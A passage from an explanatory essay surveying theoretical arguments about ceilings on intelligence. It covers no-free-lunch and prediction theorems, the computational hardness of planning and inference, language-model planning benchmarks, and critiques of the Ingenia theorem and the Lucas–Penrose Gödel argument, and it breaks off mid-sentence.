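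Lattimore and Hutter's results suggest that a single learner could do well on a wide range of problems in a world with regularities. Wolpert responds that this work simply assumes a distribution that favours simple functions. Lattimore and Hutter do assume one, but the question here is only about a world with regularities.

However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction. It would have to determine which programs eventually produce more output and which run forever without producing any more, and Turing's theorem rules out a general method for doing this.

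### Every learner has a blind spot

Other theorems don't rely on averaging over problems. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and tries to predict each one before it appears. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It has unlimited time and memory, so any limit on what it can learn is an absolute ceiling.

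Any computable learner fails on at least one computable sequence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gives the construction in a paper on universal prediction:

1. Run the learner before it has seen any digits, and make the first digit the opposite of its prediction.
2. Show it that digit, and make the second digit the opposite of its next prediction.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

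The learner gets every digit wrong. But the sequence isn't random, because adding a little code to the learner's own program is enough to generate it. Another learner that contains this longer program can predict every digit.

For example, a learner that guesses 0 first and then always predicts a repeat of the last digit gets every digit of 101010… wrong. One that guesses 0 first and then always predicts a change gets every digit of 111111… wrong. A third learner could start with the first strategy and switch to the other after each mistake. It would soon learn both sequences, but it would get every digit of 11001100… wrong. A fourth learner could handle that sequence as well, but it would fail in the same way on some other sequence.

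Belot proves that for every computable learner, another one learns everything the first does and more, so no learner is the best. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already described a version of this result. Belot also shows that each learner has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and learns none of the same sequences.

These theorems establish different absolute ceilings for different learners. If a brain's predictions are computable, then for any particular person there is a sequence that would fool them forever. But whatever produced it would have to work out that person's next guess at every step. Weather and proteins don't do this, though an opponent might. In a guessing game, a fast mind with an exact copy of a slower one could win every round, unless the slower mind chose at random.

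### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used the same construction to ask whether a short, elegant program could learn all reasonably simple sequences. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least *n* bits long, apart from a fixed constant. If the predictor were much shorter, a program of fewer than *n* bits could generate the sequence it always gets wrong, yet the predictor would have to learn that sequence too.

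A program only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies the predictions of one that has matched the data so far. It must include a count of how many of those programs produce endless sequences, which takes about *n* bits to write down. The method is hopeless in practice, since even for *n* = 100 there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to run.

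Legg's theorem means that no small program can learn every pattern, no matter how much data it sees. This doesn't set a ceiling for AI near the human level, because a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and developers can make it larger. If anything, the theorem implies that minds that can grow have an advantage.

### What one predictor can have that another lacks

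Ebtekar and colleagues ask how much better one predictor could be than another if computing time were unlimited. What counts as "simple" depends on the programming language, so they give Solomonoff induction access to everything the learner can already access, which they call its information vantage point. This could include the contents of the learner's computer and a copy of the internet.

They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival can outperform this predictor only to the extent that the rival's program contains extra information about the data. For example, a program that already contained next year's football results would easily outperform it at predicting them. But nobody can create such information just by thinking harder or designing a better algorithm.

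If this ideal were achievable, all kinds of mind with the same information would have nearly the same ceiling on prediction. The paper cites early signs that current AI systems approximate it, including networks that learned to predict new sequences after training only on the output of random programs. But the theorem allows unlimited computing time, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data for other work, so real minds might still differ greatly in how well they use the same information.

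### Ranking minds that act

Prediction is only part of intelligence, and the guarantees get weaker when a system also has to act. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to make predictions, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure if both use the same reference machine, the universal machine that determines how long each program is.

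Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much that choice matters. For prediction, a different reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two machines, but there is no such limit on errors for agents that act.

Suppose doing nothing earns an agent 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while acting could earn it as much as 1. Under a badly chosen reference machine, one very simple hypothesis is that the world behaves normally until the agent acts, and then yields no reward forever. If the agent assigns this hypothesis a probability of 91%, its expected reward for acting is at most 0.09, so it does nothing. As long as it does nothing, that world and the normal one look exactly alike, so it never discovers its mistake.

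Leike and Hutter prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can get almost the highest score if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Another reference machine can give AIXI almost the lowest score. They regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural one. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't provide a neutral ranking of minds, even with unlimited computing power. In practice, an agent can avoid this particular trap by exploring more, but it then risks doing something harmful.

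### Specialists and generalists with the same budget

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task would approach zero in the second system. They conclude that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

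On any single task, the best possible specialist can't be worse than a generalist with the same budget, because it could always copy whatever the generalist does for that task. The size of its advantage depends on how much the generalist's tasks have in common.

Suppose a specialist spends 100 units of training on one task, and a generalist spends 10 units on each of ten tasks. If each unit spent on one task is worth *s* units on any other, the generalist has the equivalent of 10 + 90*s* units of training on each task.

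| Value of training on another task (*s*) | Generalist's effective training per task | Specialist's training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the tasks interfere) | 5.5 | 100 |
| 0 (nothing in common) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 100 |

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that structure shared between tasks can help, but they also describe negative transfer, in which tasks compete for space in the network or pull its parameters in different directions. Their best example of specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures with an architecture and training designed for that task.

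A generalist can have the advantage when examples are scarce. If only 5 units of training data exist for a task, a strict specialist can use only those 5. A generalist that also spends its other 95 units on related tasks, with *s* = 0.5, gets the equivalent of 52.5 units. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend learning general knowledge from unlabelled data, partly because many tasks have too few labelled examples.

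A single system can also contain specialised parts. Some language models send each input to a small part of the network that suits it, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite these models as evidence that specialisation works better than generality. They may be right that the parts should specialise, but the whole system still performs all the tasks.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bid against one another to work on financial questions. One agent had all four available tools, but specialists often outbid it. The paper attributes this to the generalist having to fit instructions for many different jobs into its prompt, while each specialist's instructions concentrated on one. This is a good reason to divide work among agents, but it is weak evidence about how much a single mind could learn.

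Different kinds of minds also rarely have equal budgets, because developers can enlarge an AI system but not a brain. A generalist with ten times each specialist's budget could match all ten specialists, even if their tasks had nothing in common.

### Ceilings relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems that general learning is meaningless until someone specifies how likely each task is. A claim about a ceiling on general capability must therefore specify the tasks, their weights and the resources. Once these are fixed, one mind can be much better than another, and the theorems do not show how far above people the best possible mind would be.

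The no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent one system from beating people at everything people care about. Its gains would have to be balanced by losses when averaged over all possible functions, but those losses could all be on patternless functions that nobody has any use for.

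## Does the hardness of planning and inference limit all minds equally?

Some problems, such as chess, have a short description and plenty of structure but still take too long to solve. Computer scientists have proved similar results about planning (finding a series of actions that reaches a goal) and inference (working out how likely something is from incomplete evidence), both of which any capable mind has to do. If planning and inference are intractable for every machine, extra computing power might add so little capability that all minds end up at about the same level.

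### Planning with simple actions

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved the best-known result about planning. It concerns a simplified world described by a list of conditions, such as "the door is open", each of which is true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The planner knows exactly how the world starts, and actions never fail. The planner only has to determine whether any series of actions reaches the goal.

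Even in this world, planning is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for all of them. Bylander proved this by turning each possible step of a computer with limited memory into an action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer would eventually answer "yes". The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

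Planning can get this hard because actions can undo one another's effects, so a plan may have to restore the same conditions many times. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At one move per second, 40 discs would take almost 35,000 years.

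Checking whether such a long plan exists takes little memory. A planner can pick a halfway state and check each half of the plan separately, splitting each half the same way until only single actions are left. With 50 conditions there are about 10¹⁵ possible states, and 50 rounds of halving are enough for a plan that visits them all. The planner has to store about one 50-bit state per round, or 2,500 bits. But it may have to try every halfway state in every round, which could take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ steps.

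Restrictions on the actions make planning easier. If actions can make conditions true but never false, nothing has to be redone, and the shortest plan has at most one action per condition. Planning is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Bylander also found a few restrictions that put planning in P. One of them covers a slightly modified blocks world, a classic test in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up always works. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even in the blocks world, so the task is much easier if any plan will do.

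### Inference from uncertain evidence

The main results on inference concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A medical network might link smoking to lung disease and lung disease to coughing, letting a doctor calculate the probability of disease in a smoker who coughs. The obvious method adds up the probabilities of every combination of the unknown variables. Forty unknown yes-or-no variables have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

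Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) that this is because a network can represent a satisfiability problem such as 3-SAT. Each of the problem's variables has a 50% chance of being true, and one last variable is true only if all the problem's conditions hold. That last variable has a nonzero chance of being true exactly when the problem has a solution.

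A rough answer would often be good enough, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even this can be hard to guarantee. Always answering 50% keeps the error to at most 50 percentage points. Guaranteeing a smaller error for every network is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing an answer within a fixed factor of the truth. Methods that use random numbers and succeed only with high probability can't efficiently achieve either accuracy for every network unless every problem in NP has an efficient method of that kind, which most complexity theorists doubt.

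The proof relies on extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the proof applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They also found an efficient approximation method for networks in which causes change the probability of each outcome by only a limited factor. For example, if 10% of healthy people cough and 60% of sick people do, the factor is six. A strict logical rule, which makes something either certain or impossible, has an infinite factor, and the 3-SAT construction depends on such rules. Noisy evidence can therefore be easier to reason about than many strict rules.

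All these results apply to brains as much as to chips. *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) describes the widely accepted invariance thesis, which holds that switching between realistic machines, including neural networks, changes the number of steps a problem takes by no more than a fixed power, such as a square or a cube. If so, a problem that takes exponential time on one machine takes exponential time on the others, though quantum computers may be an exception. The conclusion that no efficient method exists also assumes that P differs from NP or, for planning, from PSPACE. But these proofs concern worst-case hardness, so they apply only to methods that must succeed every time.

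### What a million times more computing power buys

For a planner that searches by brute force, the cost grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. If there are *b* options at each step, the next *d* steps can go in *b*ᵈ different ways. A planner that can examine *N* positions can therefore look ahead about

*d* = log *N* / log *b*

steps. The table shows the result for different values of *N* and *b*.

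| Positions examined | 2 options per step | 5 options per step | 30 options per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 20 steps | 8.6 steps | 4.1 steps |
| 10¹² | 40 steps | 17 steps | 8.1 steps |
| 10¹⁸ | 60 steps | 26 steps | 12 steps |

Each row has a million times more computing power than the one above it. That adds about 20 steps when each step has two options, but only about four when each step has 30, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position.

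Van Rooij makes the same point with running times. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps for *n* items takes about four months to handle 30 items at 100 steps per second. A machine 100 times faster finishes in about 30 hours, but in four months it could handle only 36 items. If the method needed *n*² steps instead, the faster machine could handle ten times as many items as the slower one in the same time.

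Better judgement has a much larger effect. Suppose a chess player can tell at a glance that only five of the 30 moves in each position are worth considering. If the player can examine 10¹² positions, this judgement lets them look 17 steps ahead instead of eight. A planner that considered all 30 moves would have to examine about 2 × 10²⁵ positions to look as far, which would take about 20 trillion times as much computing power. Better judgement also makes extra computing power more useful, because having a million times as much adds nearly nine steps instead of four.

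This calculation leaves out the time that judgement takes and the risk of dismissing a good move. If evaluating each position takes 1,000 times longer, the player can examine only 10⁹ of them and look about 13 steps ahead, which is still better than eight. A player who overlooks the best move 1% of the time will keep the best line of play through all 17 steps in 84% of cases, but a 5% error rate reduces this to 42%.

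DeepMind's program AlphaZero showed that better judgement can make up for less search. It convincingly beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs of the time, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. By playing against itself, it had learned which moves were worth examining. A mind with more computing power can therefore use some of it to improve its judgement, rather than using it all to search more deeply.

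Planning a few steps further ahead can also decide a contest. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, which keeps differences in depth small. But a chess player who reliably sees four steps further than an otherwise equal opponent will usually win, even though both are very far from solving chess.

### How limited minds cope

Bylander remarks that no intelligent creature has time to carry out an intractable computation. People plan and make inferences, so they can't be solving these problems in full generality, and an AI could match them without doing so either. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, argues from this observation that a theory of how people think is plausible only if a brain could feasibly do the computation it describes. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* applies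 the same constraint to artificial systems.

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that accepting approximate answers is not enough to make inference tractable. For example, it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of some evidence, such as the combination of illnesses that best accounts for a patient's symptoms, and it is still NP-hard to find one that is nearly as probable. Approximate methods often work well in practice, which the paper attributes to inputs that happen to make the problem easy.

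In Bayesian networks, the easy inputs include those with few loops among the variables. *Treewidth* measures roughly how many variables a method must consider together because of these loops. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable if the treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values. For example, 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, but if the treewidth is three, exact inference needs only about 1,600 table entries.

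The travelling salesman problem also has easy cases. If all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route follows the circle. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* points out that the problem is still relatively easy when most cities lie on the circle and only a few are inside it.

The field of parameterised complexity studies cases like these. It distinguishes the size of the input, *n*, from some other feature of the problem, *k*, such as the number of cities inside the circle. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *c* is a constant and *f* can grow arbitrarily fast. Any exponential growth in the number of steps then depends only on *k*.

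One of van Rooij's illustrations is a problem called vertex cover, which a party host might face. The host has a list of 1,000 possible guests, some of whom don't get along, and wants to leave out at most ten so that no quarrelling pair remains. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. But the host has to leave out at least one person from each quarrelling pair, so they can pick a pair, try both options and repeat this up to ten times. This produces at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A longer guest list adds only a modest amount of work, while each additional person the host is willing to leave out can double the work.

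Under an older version of the tractable cognition thesis, people can solve only problems in P. Van Rooij considers this too strict and proposes that human abilities are fixed-parameter tractable, with a parameter *k* that is small in everyday life.

If a problem requires checking 2ᵏ combinations, the largest *k* a mind can handle depends on its speed. In an hour, a person who checks one combination per second can handle *k* = 11, and a chip that checks a billion per second can handle *k* = 41. A billion-fold advantage in speed therefore adds only 30 to *k*. If many useful problems have a *k* between 12 and 41, the chip can solve them in that hour and the person can't, but if most have a *k* in the hundreds, neither can solve those.

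Good shortcuts can avoid the search. *Explaining Necessary Truths* (Kardeş and DeDeo, 2025) gives a puzzle with four true-or-false variables and six conditions. The variables have 16 possible combinations, but two of the conditions are "C or D is true" and "C is true or D is false", so C must be true whatever D is. The remaining conditions then settle A, B and D in turn, without guessing. Other puzzles have no such shortcut, so the solver has to guess and back up after each contradiction. Kardeş and DeDeo expect people to face the same limits as computer programs on such puzzles, unless they have a special faculty of insight that machines lack.

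People can also avoid solving the same problem twice. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as an external memory that lets each generation use earlier solutions instead of working them out again.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Forecasts of chaotic systems run into a similar limit. In a system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. If they double every *τ* days, a forecast stays useful for about

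*T* = *τ* × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

days. Measurements that are a million times more precise therefore extend the forecast by about 20 doubling times, however long it was before.

A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes one digit of the starting number. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits can forecast about 20 steps, and a million times more precision adds about 20 digits and therefore about 20 steps.

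If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, a million-fold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however precise the measurements. If Lorenz was right, every kind of mind faces about the same ceiling on weather forecasting.

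Better judgement helps less in weather forecasting than in planning. A better model of the atmosphere introduces fewer errors, but neither a better model nor a faster computer can supply details that nobody measured. Forecasters can still answer easier questions. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Acting on a system can also remove the need for a long forecast. A person balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by correcting its movement several times a second. A faster mind could make corrections sooner and control systems that are too unstable for a person, even if it couldn't forecast them much further ahead.

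### Language models on planning tasks

Tests of language models show how much practical planning ability can improve even though the general problem remains PSPACE-complete. A few years ago, several studies concluded that these models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer models with classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan.

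The researchers created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. Each model received a formal description of the task and had one attempt, without any tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long, and a separate program checked the models' plans. Scorpion Maidu, one of the classical planners in the table, won the competition's track for this kind of planning.

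| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
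| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The blocks world tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an older test that researchers often gave to language models. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for one elevator task.

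The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern many times, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In the blocks world, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks, the strategy that makes Bylander's version easy. It did much worse than the planners on the rovers tasks, and every system failed more than half of the tasks in Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete in its general form. Using the better of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, so the two have quite different weaknesses even though the same theorems apply to both.

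Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The number of tasks solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, but by only 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memories of similar tasks may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, the number it solved still fell only from 141 to 134.

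Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a larger effect in their own blocks world test. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when they renamed every predicate, such as "on" or "clear". Renaming doesn't change the possible plans, so it can't make the search harder. The model therefore failed partly because it had trouble interpreting the problem, a difficulty unrelated to PSPACE-completeness.

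Debnath and colleagues also tried to estimate the length of the shortest plan without finding the plan itself. The best predictor was a decades-old heuristic that assumes actions never undo anything, much like Bylander's easier version of planning. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths, compared with 0.40 for a neural network the researchers designed for the purpose.

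The language models in Corrêa and colleagues' test used far more computing power than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds for the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Classical planners also keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a more lopsided result. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 blocks world tasks and all 48 tasks in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. The classical planner Fast Downward solved 27% of the blocks world tasks and 15% of the Grippers tasks within a 300-second limit. However, the researchers chose tasks to be hard for classical planners, and both domains have simple, repetitive solutions.

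Language models can also guide an ordinary search. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a model writes a short program, called a heuristic, that estimates how close each state is to the goal, and a planner uses it to decide where to search next. According to the project's *leaderboard*, GPT-5's heuristics solved 450 of 720 tasks. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) compares such heuristics with an established planner on 143 tasks that both solved. The model-written heuristics led to fewer search steps on 92 of them, though the typical reduction was only about 12%, and the two planners count steps somewhat differently.

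A model can also translate a problem into a formal language and leave the search to a planner. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) found that models handled much larger blocks world problems this way than when they wrote the plans themselves. But the planner ran out of time as the problems grew, so the researchers had to check the translations directly.

Seipp argued in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is rarely the best choice, and that it should build planners instead. The model then has to do the heavy computation only once for each type of problem, and the planner it writes can search at the speed of ordinary software.

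## Has anyone proved that machines must stay below human beings?

The hardness of planning and inference limits both brains and chips, but several other arguments would put a ceiling on machines alone. One is that nobody can feasibly train a machine to behave like a person. An older one is that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can prove. Others are based on the claim that minds are too complex for any computer to model. If any of these arguments were correct, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the human level would be out of reach, and no takeoff would happen.

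### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI with machine learning. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of *n* bits, and a fixed number of the possible behaviours are appropriate in each one.

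Ingenia has it much easier than real engineers do. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Some program that does the job also definitely exists. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of at most *K* bits for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is appropriate in situation *s*] ≥ chance + ε(*n*).

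Here "chance" is the share of all behaviours that are appropriate in a situation, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. With 100-bit situations, for example, beating chance by one percentage point could be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

The Ingenia theorem states that no efficient method can do this. The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples of *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true:

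1. Some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of at most *k* bits does more than negligibly better than guessing.

The solver has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run Ingenia's method several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Otherwise, one almost certainly wouldn't.

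To see why the test works, suppose the learning method finds a program that is right 51% of the time whenever a perfect program exists, and that no program can exceed 50.1% when no perfect program exists. A test on 100,000 fresh examples would have a typical random error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Like most hardness results, it rests on an unproven assumption, that the hardest problems in NP have no efficient methods, even ones that use random numbers.

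Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because efficient ways to make and join the pieces would together be an efficient way to make the whole. Since they accept that cognition is a form of computation, the ceiling they propose depends on available resources and is not absolute.

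### An arbitrary distribution in place of the human one

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of *D* during their argument. They introduce it as a description of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore establishes only that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

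Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" without changing the mathematics. The result would be a proof that learning to label the photographs is intractable, though a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A similar substitution would rule out learning to tell whether a picture is, on average, brighter than mid-grey.

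The low standard Ingenia has to meet causes a similar problem. Suppose the possible behaviours are all replies of up to 50 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a random reply is almost never appropriate. A program that always replies "I don't know" would do far better than chance, because people often say this. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard low to make their theorem stronger, but human behaviour is so far from random that a one-line program can meet it.

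In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges criticizes an illustration from the same work in which a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges argues that reasoning from such numbers would also rule out a phone's autocorrect. A huge number of possible inputs is indeed no obstacle by itself. There are also about 10²⁷⁰ pairs of 135-digit numbers, and the school method can multiply any pair using 18,225 single-digit multiplications. But the objection doesn't refute the theorem, which rests on the reduction rather than on a count.

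Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable, but cryptographic rules wouldn't show that machines must stay below people. People can follow these rules with pen and paper, and some rules scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work them out from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps, or a program that carries out the rule. A person who saw only the scrambled messages couldn't learn the rule either, so the comparison gives people no advantage over machines.

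A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, have a bias that suits photographs. Perhaps no architecture suits human behaviour equally well, but nobody has proved this. Guerzhoy leaves open whether machine learning can reach human level.

### Evolution, children and the authors' later defence

The existence of human minds is a problem for any claim that making them is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if a physical process on Earth produced human-level language, and if doing so is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in the unlikely event. A simpler response is to reject the premise that producing such minds is intractable.

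Defenders of the theorem could reply that evolution solved a different problem, since it had no human behaviour to imitate and produced people by selecting for survival and reproduction over billions of years. But AI developers don't have to rely on imitation either. AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any human without playing like one. The Ingenia theorem concerns how closely a machine can match human behaviour, so even a repaired version wouldn't rule out reaching human-level capability without imitation.

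Children are a more direct counterexample, because they learn human behaviour largely from examples, within a few years. Evolution gave them biases that help them do this, and the theorem doesn't show that a machine couldn't have such biases too.

The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't discuss this objection. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026), two of the 2024 authors write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They cite the theorem for this but don't answer Guerzhoy or explain how evolution succeeded. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend.

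Van Rooij and Guest also argue that every existing computational model of cognition either works only in a narrow domain or is intractable. This is a fair criticism of the theories cognitive scientists have produced so far. But according to van Rooij's own tractable cognition thesis, human brains think with feasible computations, so some feasible way of thinking as broadly as people do must exist.

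Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Careful tests may well reveal differences between AI systems and people, but a difference doesn't have to be a weakness. For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic very differently from a person, and much better.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that machines face an absolute ceiling that people don't. They relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* can't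 prove it. If *F* proved *G*, *F* would be inconsistent. So *F* can't prove *G*, which means that *G* is true.

Lucas and Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some formal system *F*.
2. *F* can't prove its own statement *G*.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. The mathematician's reasoning is therefore not equivalent to *F*, or to any other formal system, so no machine can match it.

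As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thought may be computation in some broader sense, of a kind that no Turing machine can carry out. Penrose doesn't conclude that thought is supernatural.

The standard reply is that step 3 is wrong. Gödel's theorem shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* itself can prove this conditional statement. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) points out that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Even great logicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that it led to a contradiction.

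The mathematician would also need to know what *F* is. A formal system equivalent to a human brain would probably be enormous, and someone who couldn't write down its axioms couldn't construct its *G*.

A similar sentence can be constructed for a person. In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else. A machine can also recognise that another machine's *G* is true if it may assume that the other machine is consistent, and Lucas could do no more than that.

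### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's and Turing's ideas to prove something more modest. They don't claim that people can outthink every machine. Their theorem is that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

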